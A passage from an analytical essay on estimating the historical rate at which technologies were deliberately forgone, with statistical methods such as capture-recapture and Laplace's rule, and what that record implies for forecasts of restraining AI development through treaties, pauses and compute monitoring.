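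Kestemont and colleagues included only written works in their estimate, so the 372 excludes tales that people told aloud but never wrote down. Similarly, Chao1 could at best estimate how many recorded refusals are missing from a set of lists, not how many ideas people dropped without writing anything down.

### Two lists of forgone technologies

The obvious lists to compare are those of Maas and AI Impacts. Maas has about 160 candidates, and AI Impacts has 17, counting the three on its separate list of other cases. If eight cases were on both lists, a purely hypothetical figure, the Lincoln-Petersen formula would give

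160 × 17 / 8 = 340

forgone technologies, about twice as many as the 169 on the two lists combined. Other overlaps give very different totals:

| Hypothetical overlap | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,720 |
| 4 | 680 |
| 8 | 340 |
| 12 | 227 |
| 17 | 160 |

AI Impacts' list is so short that chance alone would leave a 95 per cent range of roughly 220 to 700, even if an overlap of eight were real and every assumption held.

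Comparing two real lists shows how hard matching is. Maas's Verfassungsblog essay mentions about 23 examples, and AI Impacts' list has 17. Only the Excalibur missile defence project appears by name in both, which gives an estimated total of 23 × 17 / 1, or 391. With looser matching, AI Impacts' entry for "various weapons" corresponds to Maas's abandoned nuclear and biological weapons programmes, and its entry for "AI winters" resembles the machine intelligence programme that DARPA cancelled. Three matches reduce the estimate to about 130, fewer than the number of candidates Maas already has.

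The two lists also use different units. AI Impacts has a single entry for various weapons, which covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, land mines and more, while Maas counts several missile defence projects separately. Splitting or merging entries changes n₁, n₂ and m, so a researcher could get almost any total from the same facts.

The lists also aren't independent. Maas recommended his longlist to other researchers in online discussions, and AI Impacts asked people for suggestions, so one list may have been a source for the other. Even without copying, famous cases are more likely to be on both lists, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are 1,000 forgone technologies, 100 famous and 900 obscure. One list has 80 famous cases and 80 obscure ones, and the other has 15 famous cases and 2 obscure ones. By chance, about 12 of the famous cases will be on both lists and probably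 none of the obscure ones. The formula then gives 160 × 17 / 12, or 227, less than a quarter of the true number.

Differences in definition push the estimate the other way. If 60 of Maas's 160 candidates don't count as restraint under AI Impacts' narrower definition, but all eight shared cases do, the estimate should be 100 × 17 / 8, or about 213. A researcher could remove the weakest candidates first by using Maas's ratings of how strong the restraint was in each case, though Maas calls these ratings subjective.

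Chao1 doesn't help with only two lists of such different lengths. With an overlap of eight, 161 cases appear once and eight appear twice, and the formula gives a total of about 1,790. But 152 of those 161 are on Maas's list only, and most of them appear once because AI Impacts' list has just 17 entries. In the formula, these count as evidence of many more unseen cases. Chao1 would need more lists, ideally of similar length and with a common definition.

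The number of distinct entries on the two lists that prove genuine once checked is a lower bound on F, but not on r, which also depends on how many technologies people built.

### A feasible study

A better study would use a fixed frame, and Japan's 1971 survey is a good candidate. Its organisers chose 644 topics without knowing what would happen, and more than 50 years have passed since its publication. Each topic specifies a stage, such as development, practical use or widespread use, so researchers wouldn't have to decide afterwards which stage to require.

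Before looking at any outcomes, the researchers would write down their full definition of a forgone technology, including a rule for mixed motives. The rule might count a case only if the technology would probably have gone ahead without the objections. They would also set an end date, such as 31 December 2025, and record when each technology was built, so they could treat those still unbuilt by then as censored cases.

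A study of restraint could follow the method in the Japanese institute's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), which reassessed 1,596 later topics. Staff first looked for press releases and news reports about each topic, then sent the doubtful topics to a network of experts. Specialists in each field made the final decisions. The new study would add "deliberately refused" to the list of reasons and require a document to support it.

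Two coders should classify every topic without seeing each other's answers. Because refusals are rare, the coders will often agree by chance, so they should report more than their percentage agreement. Suppose each coder marks 10 topics out of 100 as refused, and only five topics are marked by both. They agree on 90 per cent of the topics, but they would agree on about 82 per cent by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance agreement, is (90 − 82) / (100 − 82), or 0.44, which is mediocre. The definition would need more work before anyone relied on the result.

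The workload would be modest. At the first assessment, 36 per cent of the 1971 topics were unrealised and another 36 per cent partly realised, or about 460 topics. If two coders each spent three hours on every topic, they would need about 2,800 hours in total, or a year and a half of one person's time. If they found 20 refusals and 380 built technologies, r would be 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent range from about 3 to 8 per cent, before allowing for coding mistakes.

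The overlap formula would also work better here than it does with the lists of Maas and AI Impacts, because everyone would use the same topics and definition. One team could search government archives for refusals while another searched company records and the trade press. If the first found 30, the second found 20, and 12 were on both lists, the formula would give 50 refusals in total, compared with the 38 the teams had found. Refusals that left no trace in either kind of record would still be missing, and famous ones would still be easier for both teams to find, so 50 would probably be too low.

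The researchers could then repeat the study with Kahn and Wiener's 135 forecasts and the older American predictions that Wise collected. If all three frames gave rates of a few per cent, it would be harder to dismiss the result as peculiar to what Japanese experts expected in 1971. If the rates ranged from 1 to 30 per cent, the choice of frame would affect the result more than the coders' decisions would.

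## How much should this record move a forecast?

Without results from such a study, forecasters of AI have had examples of forgone technologies but no reliable estimate of how often technologies are forgone. Most have listed a few cases and then chosen a probability on other grounds.

### Early uses of the record

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, multiplies ten conditional probabilities to estimate the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. The ten include a 70 per cent chance that humans won't deliberately stall the technology and a 90 per cent chance that early AGIs won't stall it either. The product of all ten is 0.4 per cent.

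To support the 70 per cent, they first list technologies that people held back for at least a few years, including biological weapons, nuclear power, human cloning, and genetic tests sold directly to Americans, which were held up from 2013 to 2017. But like the longer collections, their list leaves out the technologies that people built, and they call the 70 per cent a guess. Their estimate seems to depend more on what they expect in the future. They think that once computers could think and talk cheaply, fear for jobs and national security would push governments to act.

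The remaining 30 per cent covers any deliberate delay that pushes the technology past 2043, so it isn't an estimate of r. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought the schedule was so tight that even a small delay could be decisive. A three-year pause that everyone later abandoned could therefore count.

Changing this one step has little effect on their forecast in absolute terms. If the chance of stalling were 2 per cent instead of 30, the forecast would rise from 0.4 to 0.56 per cent, and if it were 60 per cent, the forecast would fall to 0.23. For someone certain of the other nine steps, raising the chance of stalling from 2 to 60 per cent would lower the forecast from 98 to 40 per cent. So the history of restraint matters most to people who think the technology is otherwise likely to arrive soon.

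Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, considered whether AI that can replace most human labour would raise world economic growth to 30 per cent a year or more this century. They judged it "unlikely" that regulation would block this, which on their scale means a probability between 10 and 33 per cent. They found only a sparse record of regulating technologies that could raise output tenfold, because few if any such technologies have existed. The closest cases they found were the farming methods of the Neolithic Revolution and the machines of the Industrial Revolution. Their historical evidence is Britain's failed ban on the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. This is weak evidence about restraint, because the ban was an attempt to keep a technology from foreigners.

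With so few close precedents, they had to choose an analogy. They expected AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect, more than the regulation of nuclear power, because the economic and military incentives to adopt AI would be so strong. This is the dispute over the denominator again, and here it decides most of the forecast. (Erdil and Besiroglu later co-wrote the Mechanize essay, which takes a firmer line.)

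In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas concludes that history should make us slightly more optimistic about restraining future technologies, but he gives no probability. His evidence can't support a much stronger claim, because his survey has no denominator and nobody has measured how many cases it misses. His cases count against a forecast of zero, but a forecaster who starts at 10 per cent can't tell from them whether to move to 11 or to 20. Maas also thinks that AI lacks some features that helped restraint in the past, or has them only weakly. In several of his cases, the technology would have taken a long time to develop without earning money along the way, a single institution controlled it, or the public disliked it.

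### Estimates from 2024 to 2026

More recent forecasts rely even less on a count of past cases. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), a crowd forecast, puts the chance of a treaty that controls or monitors AI development at 19 per cent by 2030, 30 per cent by 2035 and 40 per cent by 2040. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* gives another snapshot of the same question, with 16 per cent by 2030 and 25 per cent by 2035. Forecasters don't have to say whether they started from a historical rate. The treaty question also differs from a question about restraint, because it counts a treaty that only monitors AI and leaves out a country that stops on its own.

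Other writers argue from incentives and from how the technology works. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, thinks political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and notes many precedents for very large efforts once the will exists. He also sees an advantage in AI's dependence on chips from a narrow supply chain. But he worries that improvements in algorithms are much harder to restrain than access to chips, and he is fairly pessimistic overall. After the heads of rival AI companies called for restraint, Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (September 2026) discussed why competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) said that slowing AI could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War, but that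 comparison doesn't give a rate at which technologies are forgone.

The most detailed recent scenario of restraint is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls its Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction", but considers it plausible enough to aim for.

### Averaging over reference classes

A forecaster who can't decide which reference class to use can take a weighted average over several. The table does this with three invented classes. Each weight is the forecaster's confidence that the class is the right guide to AI.

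| Class | Rate of restraint | Weight | Adds | Reversed weight | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All technologies | 2% | 0.5 | 1 point | 0.2 | 0.4 points |
| Technologies that alarmed the public | 20% | 0.3 | 6 points | 0.3 | 6 points |
| Alarming technologies that few could build | 60% | 0.2 | 12 points | 0.5 | 30 points |
| **Average** | | | **19%** | | **36%** |

Reversing the weights nearly doubles the answer without any change to the historical data. Twelve of the 19 points come from the narrow class, which the forecaster trusted least. Doubling the rate for all technologies from 2 to 4 per cent would raise the average by only one point, whereas halving the narrow class's rate of 60 per cent would lower it by six. The narrow class therefore affects the average most, and it is also the hardest to measure because it has so few members.

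Averaging can also mislead because AI could belong to all three classes at once. Suppose people forwent four of 20 alarming technologies and four of 20 highly profitable ones, with five technologies on both lists. Averaging the two rates gives 20 per cent for a technology that is both alarming and profitable. But the true rate for those five could be anywhere from zero, if every forgone technology was on only one list, to 80 per cent, if the same four forgone technologies were on both. Averaging is a reasonable way to express uncertainty about which class to use, but it can't replace counting how many technologies with both features were forgone.

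### What five precedents allow

Suppose a researcher finds five close precedents for AI and people built all five. The observed rate of restraint is zero, but a forecast of zero would be far too confident. The usual correction is Laplace's rule of succession:

estimate = (number forgone + 1) / (number of cases + 2)

With none forgone in five cases, this gives 1/7, or about 14 per cent.

The rule assumes a uniform prior, meaning that before looking at any cases, the researcher considers every rate from zero to 100 per cent equally likely. The five cases then make high rates implausible. If the true rate were 50 per cent, people would build all five technologies only about 3 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent if it were 10 per cent. Averaging over all possible rates, weighted by how well each fits the five cases, gives an estimate of 1/7. The uncertainty is still large, with a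 5 per cent chance that the true rate is above 39 per cent.

This answer depends a lot on the prior. A uniform prior implies an estimate of 50 per cent before any evidence, so the five cases have lowered it by 36 points. Someone else might begin at 5 per cent, with about as much confidence as 20 earlier cases would justify. The same five cases would lower that person's estimate by one point, to 1/25, or 4 per cent.

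Small samples are also sensitive to omissions. If the researcher missed one close precedent that people did forgo, adding it raises the rule's estimate from 14 per cent to 2/8, or 25 per cent. The number of precedents also depends on how the researcher divides up history. Counting the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions as one case each, with no restraint in either, gives 1/4, or 25 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu name three machines from the Industrial Revolution: the steam engine, the spinning jenny and the cotton gin. Counting those separately gives four cases and lowers the estimate to 1/6, or 17 per cent, without any new evidence.

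### A rate that may be changing

All these calculations assume that the chance of restraint stays the same. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* gives one reason it might fall over a technology's life. Inventing takes skilled people, capital and the prospect of profit, and Heninger argues that countries which flout international norms seldom have all three. Copying is easier because the designs already exist and everyone can see the benefits. He concludes that regulation can prevent innovation much more easily than it can prevent proliferation.

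In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (not the Barnett of the Mechanize essay) considers a plan in which governments ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power, and gather AI chips into data centres they can monitor. He identifies 15 developments that could make the plan harder or impossible. For example, chips could spread too widely for governments to find them, through smuggling or ordinary sales. He considers four of the developments reversible, six difficult to reverse and five almost impossible to reverse.

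Better algorithms are among the five. Estimates of how much they reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Suppose that training some dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today. In two years, training it in the same amount of time would take about 11,000 chips at the slower rate and 28 at the faster one. 11,000 chips would be hard for an inspector to miss, but an inspector might never find 28. This calculation assumes that research continues freely, whereas Barnett's plan would restrict it. He says there are no clear points of no return, so his argument supports the claim that the chance of restraint falls over time, but it doesn't show how fast.

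*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how the chance could shrink even during a pause. Two rival countries stop developing more capable AI when one is six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumed work on the day the pause began, it would need 12 months to catch up, which gives the leader time to notice and respond. But both countries' computing power continues to double every six months. After two years of pause, the follower could catch up in 5.74 months, so the leader would have to spend more on closer monitoring. In Gan's example, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth once the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

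The pause can last 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much, but no agreement is worthwhile even at the start if it costs twice as much. The pause in Plan A lasts five years. These figures come from an illustrative scenario with assumed costs and benefits, so the direction of the change is more informative than the exact timing. The model shows only when cooperation would be worthwhile for both sides, and they might still choose to race.

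The Metaculus forecasts don't show the same decline, at least for signing a treaty. They imply that if there is no treaty by 2030, the chance of one in the next five years is 11 out of 81, or 14 per cent. If there is still none by 2035, the chance for the following five years is 10 out of 70, again 14 per cent.

The chance r can hold steady or even rise if governments become more willing to act while their action becomes less likely to work. In the earlier history of 1,400 technologies, r was 2 per cent, from a 5 per cent chance of an attempt and a 40 per cent chance that it would succeed. If alarm later raises the chance of an attempt to 50 per cent, and the spread of chips lowers its chance of success to 10 per cent, r rises to 5 per cent. But a legislature planning a ban would be much worse off than before, because its chance of success would have fallen from 40 to 10 per cent.

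### Conditions instead of a rate

If the chance of restraint depends so much on circumstances, it may be better to study the conditions under which restraint held than to count how often it did. Erdil and Besiroglu list one such open question: how a technology's value affects the strength of the regulation against it, and whether regulatory delays follow a regular pattern as that value increases. An answer would be more useful for forecasting AI than an average rate of restraint across technologies as different as telephones, paper clips and bombs.

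Gan suggests that cooperation is also easier with verifiable terms, few players and a large shared stake. Nuclear arms limits, the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals and the Paris Agreement on climate change all had terms that the parties could check. An American–Chinese pause would have few players and a large stake, so its success might depend on whether each side could check the other's compliance.

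Studying the conditions under which restraint holds also has a statistical advantage, because a comparison between groups can remain accurate under some selection effects that make a base rate unreliable. In an invented set of 100 attempts at restraint, the parties could check each other's compliance in 50. Restraint held in 30 of those 50 and in 10 of the other 50. The odds of success were therefore 30 to 20 where checking was possible and 10 to 40 where it was not, which makes them six times as high with checking. The table shows what a historian would find in four different records of these attempts.

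| Record | Checkable: held, failed | Not checkable: held, failed | Overall success rate | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and accurate | 30, 20 | 10, 40 | 40% | 6 |
| Nine in ten successes missing from both groups | 3, 20 | 1, 40 | 6% | 6 |
| Half the checkable successes missing, nine in ten of the others | 15, 20 | 1, 40 | 21% | 30 |
| Half the uncheckable failures recorded as successes | 30, 20 | 30, 20 | 60% | 1 |

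In the second row the overall success rate is badly wrong, but the odds ratio is still 6, because the losses affected both groups equally. Medical researchers rely on the same property when they compare patients with a rare disease to people without it.

The objection is that evidence about conditions comes from the same selected cases, and cases with and without inspections are unlikely to go missing at the same rate. A treaty with inspectors leaves a text and an archive, while restraint without inspections may leave nothing. In the third row, this difference makes checking look five times as important as it was. Secret violations have the opposite effect, because violations of a ban that nobody can check are more likely to go undetected, and in the fourth row they make checking look useless.

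Gan's three examples have this problem too, because all of them are agreements that states reached. Testing how much checking matters would also require cases of failed negotiations and of bans that held without inspections. The Soviet biological weapons programme, which violated a treaty that had no inspections, fits the idea that checking matters. But that violation was discovered, and a convention that every state obeyed would have attracted much less attention.

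Forecasters can observe AI's present conditions without consulting the historical record. Rodriguez and Cox report in a summary of Plan A that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare to one another. Inspectors could verify that figure today and again in five years. Forecasters still need historical cases like those in the table to estimate how much such concentration raises the chance that restraint holds.
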